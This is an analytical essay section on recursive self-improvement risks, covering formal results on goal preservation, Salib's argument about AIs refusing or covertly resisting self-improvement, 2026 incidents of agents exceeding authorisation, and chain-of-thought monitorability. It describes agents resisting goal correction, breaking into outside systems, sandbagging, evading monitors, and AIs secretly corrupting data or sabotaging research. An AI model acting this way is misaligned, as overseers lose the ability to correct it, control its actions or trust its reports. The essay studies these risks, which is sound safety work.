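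A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct specification, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In another of Salib's examples, an AI earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest took one key. Chests always outnumbered keys during training, so it made sense for the AI to collect every key. In an environment with twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys it could before opening the last chest.

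These failures were harmless and occurred in systems far simpler than an automated researcher. They are good evidence that a system's learned goal can differ from its intended one, but weak evidence about how often this would happen in more capable systems or how much harm it would do.

The fifth premise depends on whether AI systems would improve faster than people could correct them, which is mostly a question of growth rates. The formal work on self-modification is relevant to the third and fourth premises because it specifies when an agent has a reason to preserve its goals and when it might change them anyway.

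### When an agent keeps its goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's claim about goal preservation into mathematics and looked for cases in which it fails. Their agent acts in a series of steps. At each step, its utility function gives the history so far a score, *sₜ*, between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximise the expected total

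s₁ + γs₂ + γ²s₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later scores count for less. The total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

Every action has two parts. The first affects the world, and the second sets the policy (the rule for choosing actions) or the utility function that the agent will use at the next step. The agent can replace either at any time, or leave both alone. Everitt and colleagues show that its choice depends on how it evaluates a future in which it has changed. They distinguish three kinds of agent:

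| Agent | Scores the future by | Predicts its future actions from | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its current or its future policy | Gives itself a trivial goal and cares only about surviving |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | The policy it will actually have | Resists modification by others |

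Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface, where a bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose, to add some numbers, that the agent now averages 0.6 per game. After the replacement, it would play carelessly and average 0.1 by its original utility function, although the new one would return 1 for every game.

The hedonistic agent compares 0.6 with 1 and replaces its utility function. The ignorant agent assumes it will keep playing as it does now, so it expects 0.6 either way and may make the change for no reason. The realistic agent compares 0.6 with 0.1 and keeps its utility function.

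The proof for the realistic agent works one step at a time. Suppose the agent's current policy is the best possible by its original utility function. If it switched to a policy that would do worse in a situation that might arise, its expected total utility would fall immediately, so it does not switch. Any policy it does switch to must be as good as the current one by the original standard. The same reasoning applies to every later switch. The agent may still change itself, perhaps to compute faster, but no change will make it worse at pursuing its original goal.

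Omohundro's conclusion therefore holds for an agent that foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its current goal. However, the theorem does not cover tampering with the evidence, so an agent that would not rewrite its goal of winning at chess might still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

The theorem assumes an explicit utility function, perfect maximisation and knowledge of what each self-modification will do. Trained models do not clearly meet any of these conditions. Salib points out that the goals a model learns are spread across billions of parameters that nobody can yet interpret. Ordinary training also does not count as self-modification in this framework, because the system learns by a fixed rule and does not choose its next policy. The theorem would apply better to a future system that chose its own updates by working out their consequences.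 Even then, it would show only that the system had a reason to keep its learned goals, which might not be the ones its developers intended.

### Why correction is hard to build in

The realistic agent is safe from its own bad updates, but it gives people no way to correct a bad goal. Suppose the chess agent's developers decide it should play instructive games rather than win. By its original standard, the agent expects to average 0.6 per game if they leave it alone and 0.3 if they change its goal. It would therefore try to stop them as long as doing so lowered its average by less than 0.3. Everitt and colleagues list this resistance as an unsolved problem with realistic agents.

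One proposed solution is to compensate the agent. If it received an extra 0.3 per game whenever people changed its goal, it would have no reason to resist, but it would also have no reason to protect the arrangement. It could leave the arrangement out when designing a successor without losing anything. A developer who only wanted to switch off one machine might accept this, but it is a serious weakness in a system that builds other systems.

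Another approach is to give the agent a permanent goal of satisfying people's preferences but leave it uncertain about what those are. If it treats people's corrections as evidence of their preferences, accepting a correction helps it achieve its goal. Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning instead replaces the agent's utility function as it goes along, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns, because every replacement is a loss by its current utility function. Even a well-designed learner has a reason to defer to people only while it believes they know something it doesn't. An agent that became wrongly certain of their preferences could ignore their objections.

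Corrigibility also depends on mechanisms outside the agent's goals, such as logs, backups and the ability to restore an earlier version. Pu and colleagues warn that if a system can revise its auditing or rollback procedures, later revisions may undermine oversight. This could happen even if the system has no goal of resisting oversight. For example, an update that removed a slow approval step might look like an efficiency gain.

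Developers today can retrain a model without its consent, which gives them a large advantage over the agent in the theorem. A model that resisted would have to act indirectly, for example by misleading its testers or sabotaging the training code. As AI systems do more of the training and testing, they have more opportunities to do this.

### Small errors in a self-modifying agent

Everitt and colleagues' agent never makes a mistake in its choices. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens to less perfect agents. It considers four flaws: choosing slightly worse actions than the best available, having a slightly wrong utility function, having slightly wrong beliefs about the world, and discounting the future too heavily.

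Only the first of these flaws can grow over time. Suppose that an agent's choices are always within a small amount, ε, of the best expected total. A loss that occurs at step *t* counts for only γᵗ⁻¹ times as much at the start. A loss of δ at that step therefore stays within the agent's margin of error as long as γᵗ⁻¹δ is no more than ε. The worst possible loss at step *t*, compared with what the unmodified agent would have achieved from the same position, is

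min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the agent can achieve a total of at most 10 from any step onward. The worst possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 by step 23, about 1 by step 45, and everything by step 67. Discounted to the starting point, losing everything at step 67 counts as a loss of less than 0.01, so the agent may accept an update that leads to it.

An agent that gives more weight to the future takes longer to reach total loss in the worst case, until about step 918 with γ at 0.99 and the same ε. Tětek and colleagues observe that none of this matters to someone who really does care so little about the future, but it does matter if developers discount the future only to make the agent's calculations manageable, while people still have to live with the results.

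The other three flaws cause losses that do not grow. If an agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε = 0.01 at every step, its worst loss is 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 in the first example. This is 20 times the careless agent's initial loss, but it is still 0.2 at step 67.

These results express both halves of the dilemma mathematically. An AI that chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong goal will stay wrong by the same amount forever. If it chooses imperfectly, as any real system will, it may lose even a correct goal. However, the calculation for the wrong goal covers only small errors, so it doesn't apply to an AI whose utility function is as wrong as one that values paper clips above human life.

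The formula describes the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues say that their results do not imply that every such agent would do this badly. In their formal model, the agent can also make any change at any time, and people have no way to correct it. They present this as an argument for more research on corrigibility. For trained models, the formula is more useful as a warning than as a forecast, because nobody can guarantee that a language model's choices are within some known ε of the best, and a "step" in the formal model does not correspond to a new release from a laboratory. The formula does show that a low error rate in each decision is not enough to guarantee good behaviour over a long series of self-modifications.

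### Trusting a successor that reasons as well

A system might try to avoid such errors by proving that each successor is safe before building it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this idea in 2013. They called an agent that builds successors with its own essential properties a "tiling" agent, by analogy with identical tiles covering a floor. They found that a theorem of logic is an obstacle to such proofs, even when the successor reasons exactly as the original does.

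The difficulty, called the Löbian obstacle, arises as follows:

1. An agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. Because the successor will be more capable, or will face situations that the agent cannot foresee, the agent cannot check each of its future actions in advance.
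3. The agent therefore needs a general guarantee that if T proves an action safe, the action really is safe.
4. Löb's theorem rules this guarantee out. If T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T can already prove φ.

In symbols, with □φ meaning "T proves φ":

if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ

T can thus prove "if T proves this statement, then it is true" only for statements that T can prove anyway. If it could do so for every statement, it could prove them all, including false ones such as 0 = 1, and a proof in T would no longer be evidence that a statement is true.

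*Tiling Agents*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, explains that in this setting trust means being able to prove that a successor's conclusions will be true. The agent has no particular reason to distrust a successor with the same axioms, but it cannot produce the proof its own rule requires. It could approve a successor with a weaker formal system, whose proofs its own system can show to be sound. But if every generation did this, each would be able to prove less than the one before, which is an odd result for self-improvement.

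In *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Fallenstein and Soares treat goal preservation as part of the wider problem of how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. If the agent could predict everything a more intelligent version would do, it would already be as intelligent. So it has to find general reasons to trust the new version, much as a person may trust a chess program to win without knowing its next move.

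The obstacle arises only if the agent requires certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit the researcher Stuart Armstrong with noticing that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties, but Demski and colleagues sketch some basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

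Current AI systems do not have to prove that their successors are safe, so Löb's theorem does not stop them from building successors. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, relies on benchmark scores instead, which avoids the logical obstacle but brings back the problems of imperfect tests and drift. Even if Löb's theorem posed no obstacle, a proof would be only as good as its definition of "safe", and nobody has a formal definition that captures everything people care about.

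### Would an AI refuse to improve itself?

Salib accepts most of the standard argument about AI risk but uses it to challenge the assumption that a capable AI would readily improve itself. If alignment is hard for people, he argues, it will also be hard for an AI that wants its successor to share its goals. A capable AI would therefore see an improved version of itself as a threat, for the same reasons that people see advanced AI as one, and would avoid self-improvement until it had solved alignment.

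Salib considers ways an AI might try to escape this conclusion. It could build a separate successor and give it a copy of its own goal. But if the goal is to maximise the paper clips the AI itself makes, the successor will try to maximise its own output, and the two will compete for steel. Salib expects such goals to be common because training normally rewards a system for what it does itself.

The AI could instead make the successor serve exactly the same objective, so that both gain or lose together. Salib replies that goal misgeneralisation can still leave them with different goals. The first AI might have learned to value bending metal into paper clips, while its successor finds that casting is more efficient and learns to value that. The successor would be an improvement by the original objective but a disaster for the first AI's own goal. Retraining the first AI carries the same risk,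 and an AI that came to value casting would not want to return to valuing bending.

Salib argues that whether and when an AI improves itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the risk of doing so, and to align its successors. If it recognises the risk first, it waits to improve itself until it can align its successors. If it can align them before it recognises the risk, it never has a reason to pause. If it can improve itself first and recognises the risk next, it improves for a while and then stops.

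Salib thinks AIs will most likely recognise the risk first, then become able to improve themselves, and only later be able to solve alignment, because most people can understand the danger of advanced AI, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at around human ability, at least if the AIs get to decide. He argues that the more dangerous orders would be likely only if alignment were surprisingly easy, in which case people would probably solve it soon too.

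The difficulty of alignment is a good reason to doubt that every capable system would improve itself as soon as it could, but a much weaker reason to expect that it would refuse. Suppose that an AI can achieve 10 units of its goal as it is, 100 if it improves and keeps its goal, and none if it improves and loses its goal. It should improve itself if the chance of keeping the goal is above 10%. If it expects people to shut it down or replace it soon, staying as it is may be worth almost nothing, and even a small chance could be enough. The AI's choice therefore depends on what it stands to lose by waiting as well as on how hard alignment is.

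Some improvements may also carry little risk to an AI's goals. When Salib posted a shorter version of the paper on the Alignment Forum website, commenters gave the examples of faster processors, an attached calculator or search engine, narrow AI tools, and temporary copies that delete themselves after a task. Each safe improvement might help the AI assess the next one. Salib accepted that some changes are safer than others, but thought the safer ones were less likely to transform an AI's abilities. He may be right about any single change, but it is less clear that he is right about a long series of them.

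Even if Salib's argument succeeds, it covers only self-improvement that an AI chooses. Laboratories are deliberately using AI to build better AI, as Salib acknowledged in the podcast. He also said that models can help train their successors by generating text for them, without being elite computer scientists. This makes his predicted order less certain, because a system might contribute to its successor long before it understood the risk. Claude's large share of the coding at Anthropic shows that RSI can go a long way without an AI choosing it, but it doesn't refute Salib, since Claude may have no lasting goals to protect.

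Salib also considers whether AIs that opposed self-improvement could jointly resist it. They might coordinate better than people by showing each other their code, and might stop people from building more capable AI by corrupting data or adding bugs to research software. He presents this as a way AI might save humanity from itself. Humans would also lose control, since the AIs would be secretly overruling the people in charge of them.

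### Improvement without a single agent

In a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler questioned the picture of advanced AI as a single self-improving agent and described it instead as a collection of services. One service might propose new model designs, another prepare training data, and others run tests or look for security flaws. Each would do a limited task with limited resources and then stop. Together they could automate AI research and improve themselves recursively, but none would have a long-term goal to protect or any reason to resist being switched off.

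If Drexler is right, RSI does not require the kind of agent the loss-of-control argument depends on, and people could get most of the benefits of a superintelligent agent without building one. Laboratories in 2026 resembled his picture in some ways. They ran many separate instances of their models on tasks people had chosen, and no single system controlled the whole process.

One reply is that people may build agents even if they don't need to. A company that has to divide every project into small tasks and check each result will be tempted by a system that can take over the whole project. At OpenAI, agents were already working for hours at a time, and the company wanted them to do more. Drexler shows there is a safer way to organise the work, but not that competing companies will choose it.

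A collection of limited services might also behave like an agent. Tětek and colleagues mention systems of services as an alternative to their own model, but note concerns that agency could emerge in them. Salib similarly compares copies of an AI to corporations and governments, whose behaviour often diverges from their members' goals. The risk probably depends on whether the services share memory and can assign one another new tasks. People can limit these connections more easily than they can read a model's goals, which favours Drexler's design.

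Drift can also happen without a single agent. A flaw can pass from one service to another through stored skills or training data, as one did between successive agents in the certificate experiment. Drexler's services would make deliberate resistance less likely, but people would still need to track how the whole collection was changing.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which their agents did more than they were authorised to do. In some, agents in security evaluations broke into outside organisations' systems. Some of Anthropic's cases involved evaluations that people had set up incorrectly.

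The incidents are relevant to the second premise because the agents did things their developers did not want. They also give some support to the third and fourth, which concern useful means and whether a system will use them. An agent with a security task can gain from extra access or information, much as the imaginary cleaning robot gains from stealing a vacuum cleaner. The agents did not need to hate people or plan to take over the world to cause harm. These incidents are more persuasive than the failures in video games because they involved some of the most capable models and affected real organisations.

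An agent may exceed its scope because it misunderstood its instructions, training rewarded it for finishing tasks by any means, or its limits were poorly defined. None of these requires a goal that lasts beyond the task. To test whether an agent was protecting such a goal, researchers could tell it that developers planned to change the goal, then see whether it interfered with the change even when doing so did not help with the task. Ordinary security incidents do not provide this evidence.

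The incidents also provide little evidence about self-modification, since an agent can break into a computer without rewriting itself or passing its goals to a successor. The companies could still stop the agents and restrict or pause their work, so the incidents were not a lasting loss of control. This is only partly reassuring, because the companies can disclose only the incidents they have noticed.

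## Loss of human understanding

People can notice that an AI system has gone wrong only if they understand enough of what it is doing. Recursive self-improvement could weaken this understanding because reviewers may not have time to read everything that AI systems produce, may be unable to follow the methods, or may lack the concepts the work depends on. More time would help with the first problem, and good tests or explanations may help with the second, but neither would help much with the third.

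People already build neural networks whose inner workings nobody can fully explain, so the problem is not entirely specific to RSI. But they know what data they used, what they changed and why. If AI systems do the building, people may lose this knowledge too.

### More work than people can read

Code per engineer at Anthropic has risen eightfold since 2024. If reviewers there once read every change, and their available time and reading speed are the same, they can now read one change in eight. Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, but this matters less here because reviewers have to read padded code too, though they can skim the repetitive parts. One in eight is only an illustration, because it assumes that nothing else about reviewing has changed.

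Reviewers who read a random eighth of the changes have a 12.5% chance of reading any particular one, but if the same flaw appears in ten changes, they have about a 74% chance of reading at least one of them. Random sampling is therefore a reasonable way to catch recurring flaws but a poor way to catch a single disastrous change. Reviewers can improve their odds by concentrating on code that affects security, training or evaluation, if they can tell which code that is.

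Engineers who no longer write code have more time to read it. An engineer who goes from spending a fifth of the day on review to four-fifths can read four times as much, for example half of all changes instead of an eighth. But *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers could spend the time they save on making models more capable, which would create even more work to oversee.

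Anthropic now also has Claude review every proposed code change. When the company checked the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, it found that this review would have caught about a third of them. That is a real gain, since the engineers who wrote the code had missed those bugs. But a test on old bugs shows little about how well Claude would catch a flaw that another model was trying to hide.

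Companies may also decide that human review takes too much time. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. One professor predicted that when AI can carry out whole cycles of research, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies will do all they can to remove people from the process. Anthropic's experience supports the prediction that humans will become the bottleneck, but whether companies try to remove them depends on what companies and governments choose to do.

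### Work that people can read but not follow

A reviewer can read every line of a change and still not know why it works. Chan and colleagues give the example of automated research that relies on new mathematics. They also warn that researchers who give up hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. In another comment, a staff member described days when everything breaks and they realise "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

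A few remarks cannot show how common this is, and there is some evidence to the contrary. Anthropic counts code as good only if another engineer can understand it and build on it. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but about equal by mid-2026, although not all agreed. Developers can ask for readable work and may get it, at least while it uses methods people already know.

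People can sometimes check a result without understanding the method that produced it. For example, finding the prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms that they are 83 and 97. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors at Anthropic to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge estimated that this work would have taken a person four years, but seeing that the errors had fallen took far less time.

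A lower error count does not show whether the fixes caused a different problem. Checking work is easier than producing it when there are tests for everything that matters, but for safety there usually aren't. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems try to hide misbehaviour. An automated laboratory could therefore keep producing results that people can verify, such as faster training, while also changing the models' honesty in ways that people cannot verify.

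Another remedy is to have the AI explain its work. A good explanation could save a reviewer weeks, and the reviewer can test it by using it to predict what the system will do in a new case. Without such a test, a clear explanation may persuade the reviewer without being accurate. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched hints they had been given. The models often made up arguments for the wrong answers instead of mentioning that they had followed the hints.

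Interpretability researchers study a model's internal calculations, which can help them check its explanations without relying on what the model outputs. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including the interpretability company Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to help monitor and debug training. This analysis could reveal that a model is using a hint it never mentions. But researchers have to recognise what they find, and they can label part of a network "deception" or "French grammar" because they already have those concepts.

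### Work that depends on concepts people lack

In October 2026, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which RSI should go ahead. Its members' proposals ranged from fixing security holes in software to making sure that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, concludes that they disagreed so widely because they were imagining different outcomes. Apart from the possibility that RSI fizzles out, he distinguishes three levels:

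1. AI becomes a much stronger version of what exists today. It breaks into computers and proves theorems far more easily, but affects the physical world only through the kinds of connections that already exist.
2. AI acts in the physical world more directly, perhaps by running factories that make robots, building new factories or launching space probes. People can still understand its reasoning.
3. AI thinks about the world in a fundamentally different way. People see things changing around them but cannot grasp what is happening, even if the AI wants to consult them.

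Conitzer compares the third level to asking a dog whether its family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can express some preferences, such as whether to eat first or go to the park, but these are of little help in choosing a country. Even after the move, the dog will not understand what happened or what the alternatives were. Similarly, people might be able to tell an AI that they dislike a result without being able to judge the choice that led to it.

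The levels combine two different changes. AI gains physical power between the first and second levels, and becomes harder to understand between the second and third. Conitzer recognises that an AI could be beyond human understanding without acting in the physical world. For example, people might build a machine from the AI's plans without knowing what the machine would do. The third kind of lost understanding is therefore possible even in a laboratory where people still carry out every physical step.

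Some people think that the third level is impossible because human intelligence is general enough to understand anything, given time. A good argument for this view is that people, unlike dogs, can write down a problem, invent a notation for it and pass on half a solution to the next generation. People have used these methods to understand things that no human brain evolved to understand. The analogy fails if people differ from dogs in kind but advanced AI differs from people only in speed and memory.

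Conitzer suggests that quantum physics may already be at the limit of what people can understand intuitively. They can predict the results of experiments, but they may need better intuitions to see what the theory makes possible. He imagines an alien with poor intuitions about ordinary mechanics that could predict the outcome of any mechanical experiment and yet never think of the wheel. The example is a persuasive illustration of the difference between predicting and inventing, but a weaker argument that the alien could not understand the wheel once somebody showed it one. People with an AI willing to teach them would be closer to that second situation.

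How long people take to understand a design may matter more than whether they eventually can. If they need ten years to learn the concepts behind a design and the system replaces that design every month, they will not understand it until long after it is gone. The belief in general human intelligence is therefore a reason to let people catch up before the next step, but not a reason to expect them to keep up without a delay.

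No AI system of 2026 has clearly reached the third level. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) recalls realising in 2023 that he would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves", but a machine can be smarter than people and still be intelligible to them. Conitzer notes that Anthropic's essay on RSI, which expects human bottlenecks to keep setting the pace of most people's lives, does not describe a third-level outcome either. He doubts that anyone has worked out which level to expect. One company researcher, speaking to Field and colleagues, compared rapid self-improvement to an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole beyond which nobody can see.

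When people lack the concepts to understand an AI system's design, the best remedies are to have AI systems teach them the new ideas or to accept only designs that people can explain. Teaching fails if the ideas are too hard for people to learn, because a simplified version may leave out the part that matters without the student being able to tell. Restricting designs would work as long as developers were willing to give up any advantages of designs that people can't explain.

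### Approval without understanding

Many plans for safe automation require a person to approve each step. Conitzer warns that these people may stop understanding the process but let it continue because of the AI's arguments that it is safe. He compares them to a judge deciding bail who learns that an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant "high-risk", and asks whether the judge would ever go against the label. He argues that if experienced judges defer to a fairly simple system in a familiar setting, people will find it much harder to contradict a superhuman AI about an even more capable AI.

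Conitzer offers no data on how often judges defer, so the example does not show that they usually do. Psychologists have studied the general tendency, which they call automation bias, among pilots, doctors and others who work with automated advice. People sometimes overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and sometimes follow its advice despite evidence against it. A judge can also read the defendant's record and hear both lawyers, whereas a person approving an AI's successor may get nearly all their information from AI.

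Human approval is meaningful oversight only if the reviewer is more likely to reject a harmful update than a harmless one. If one proposed update in ten is harmful, a reviewer who understands the updates might reject 80% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones, so that only about 2.3% of the approved updates are harmful. A reviewer who nearly always defers might reject 1% of each, which leaves 10% of the approved updates harmful, the same as with no review. A reviewer who rejected half of all updates at random would look strict but would also leave the figure at 10%.

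A reviewer who does not understand an AI's proposed update can still do some good. They can enforce simple rules, such as a ban on updates that delete logs, and refuse to proceed until an outside test is complete. They also give the organisation someone who is responsible for the decision. But these benefits come from the rules and tests, and most of them are lost if the reviewer sets the rules and tests aside because the AI has a good argument.

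AI reviewers may also accept plausible arguments too readily. Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. The reviewer missed 19% of them when it saw only a log of the earlier model's actions, but 51% when it could also read that model's full reasoning. OpenAI has not explained the difference or said how many records the comparison covered. AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. The result may not apply to other pairs of models or to people, but it is a reason not to assume that more explanation always improves oversight.

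### How to measure oversight

Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. By this definition, the deferring reviewer has authority but very little oversight. They call the difference between the oversight that a process needs and the oversight it gets the *oversight gap*:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

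The gap between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved can grow even while oversight increases. If, for simplicity, both are measured in hours of competent review, a laboratory that needs 1,000 hours a week and does 800 has a gap of 200. If automation then raises the need to 3,000 hours and better tools raise the amount achieved to the equivalent of 2,000, oversight has more than doubled, but the gap has grown to 1,000.

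Automation could also narrow the gap. AI agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously in a way that human employees would not accept. More capable systems may make fewer mistakes and so need less oversight. On the other hand, they may produce far more work, a company may employ fewer people to check it, and each decision may have larger consequences. Chan and colleagues do not claim to know which effects will win, and they propose 14 measures to help find out. Six of these bear most directly on oversight:

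| Measure | What it would record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of oversight systems | How often they catch an AI told to sabotage research | Does not show whether an AI would do this unprompted |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | How staff use AI when choosing research priorities, training runs and releases | Relies on what staff report |
| Researchers' time | How many hours people spend on oversight | Counts careless hours too |
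| Reviews of past work | How much AI-produced work has defects, at each level of oversight | Takes a great deal of effort and misses undiscovered defects |
| Subversion incidents | How often, and how seriously, AI systems try to undermine real research | Misses attempts that nobody detects |
| Permission lists | What AI systems may do with and without human approval | Does not show whether approval is meaningful |

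Reviews of past work come closest to measuring the gap in human understanding. If work checked by people contains as many defects as unchecked work, the checking is probably achieving little. This comparison can mislead if people check only the hardest work, so a company would learn more by assigning some reviews at random. Anthropic's study of the bugs behind past incidents is a partial example of a review of past work, though it tested an AI reviewer rather than the human ones.

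The other measures are more useful in combination. Chan and colleagues would be especially concerned if AI took a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects in its work increased. A fall in subversion incidents might mean that the models had become safer or just better at hiding subversion, and a laboratory would need the results of its oversight tests to tell which. Companies would have to collect most of this information themselves, and Chan and colleagues suggest that they could report the sensitive parts confidentially to governments or auditors.

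### Whether models' written reasoning is still informative

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. This has given developers an unusual chance to see a model's plan before the model carries it out. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that reading the chain of thought for signs of intended misbehaviour was a promising but imperfect safety method, and that developers could easily lose it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the chain of thought can work far better than monitoring only a model's actions and answers.

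Models' written reasoning was never a complete record of how they reached their answers. Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about test questions in April 2025, according to Exame. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. These figures may understate how informative the reasoning is. Zaman and Srivastava later found that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that omitted the hint counted as faithful by other measures.

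Monitoring is safer if models cannot easily change their written reasoning to hide something. In March 2026, OpenAI reported encouraging results in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Six months later, the company released GPT-6 Astra, which could control its reasoning much better. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, when reasoning was roughly a thousand tokens (words or parts of words) long, Astra followed instructions to alter it in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

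OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the September release acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage. In some simulated attacks, according to Financial Express, it used its tools without writing any reasoning at all. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to check alignment that do not depend on the chain of thought.

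These results show what Astra can do when instructed, and OpenAI stresses that most of them come from such adversarial tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is an improvement if the monitors detect misbehaviour equally well in both models. If they rely partly on written reasoning, some of the drop could reflect what Astra leaves out of that reasoning. OpenAI later added a warning to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable, and that readers should consider the limits of monitoring.

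OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) measures how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they control what they do write, though OpenAI calls both measures imperfect. Models that were better at predicting text during their initial training, and some with new architectures, could do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on data from other models could increase their control over it. The finding about training data is particularly relevant to RSI, because each model may produce much of the next one's training data.

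A model's ability to control its written reasoning does not prove that it intends to deceive. Inc. Russia's summary of the November research reports that models with more control were not always better at evading monitors. It also describes an economic problem that OpenAI had identified earlier. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes perform as well as a larger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power. Developers may therefore have to pay for legible reasoning, and a company that doesn't pay will have cheaper products.

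A model's architecture can also make its reasoning harder to follow. Astra uses a "looped" design, in which information passes through the same parts of the network several times, so the model can do more work before it writes anything. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might take the design further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to help create an industry-wide standard.

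By late 2026, written reasoning was still useful but less dependable than a year earlier. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz predicts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning will soon have little value where it matters most, if it has any now. But he accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they have access to both the reasoning and the actions. Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's outside assessors, is due to test whether the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion would be detectable.

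There is also a possible repair. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They measure this with mutual information:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

C is the chain of thought, Y is the output, and H is uncertainty. The equation gives how much reading the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the output. If a response is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the uncertainty is one bit. If the chain of thought lets a reader predict either outcome with 90% accuracy, about 0.47 bits remain, so reading it has removed about 0.53 bits.

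The method uses no monitor during training, so it does not teach the model to write reasoning just to satisfy one. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, for instance because earlier training had compressed it or taught the model to obscure it from a monitor. Monitoring improved in all three cases, and the method also helped with models whose reasoning had not been degraded. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline is irreversible. However, reasoning can predict an output without revealing the motive behind it. It is also not yet known whether the method works on a model as capable as Astra that has learned to hide something without anyone intending it.

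### Whether understanding matters for its own sake

Even if people could reliably stop or redirect an AI system without understanding it, and its results were good, they might still lose accountability. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability and that developers should not sacrifice scrutiny for new capabilities. Switching off a system can end a harmful action, but it does not explain to the victims why the action happened or who could have prevented it.

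People may also have a right to reasons. A defendant can challenge a judge's mistaken reason for refusing bail, but cannot do this when an AI system makes the decision and nobody can explain it. Even if the system's predictions were more accurate than the judge's, many people would think it had treated the defendant badly. A whole society could have the same complaint if it had to live with changes made for reasons that no person knew.

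However, people already depend on much that they do not understand. Doctors used general anaesthetics for over a century without fully understanding how they worked, and few patients would have preferred to wait until they did. Most citizens could not explain how a power station or a central bank works. But doctors knew what an anaesthetic was supposed to do and could see whether it had worked, and engineers can explain the power station. At Conitzer's third level, nobody would be able to give such an explanation.

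The loss can also be personal. One Anthropic employee wrote that on days when everything works, "I can't help but think nothing I do matters". For people who value discovery, correct answers from a machine do not replace finding things out themselves. This loss remains even if the machine is perfectly safe, though a patient waiting for a cure could reasonably think it worth accepting.

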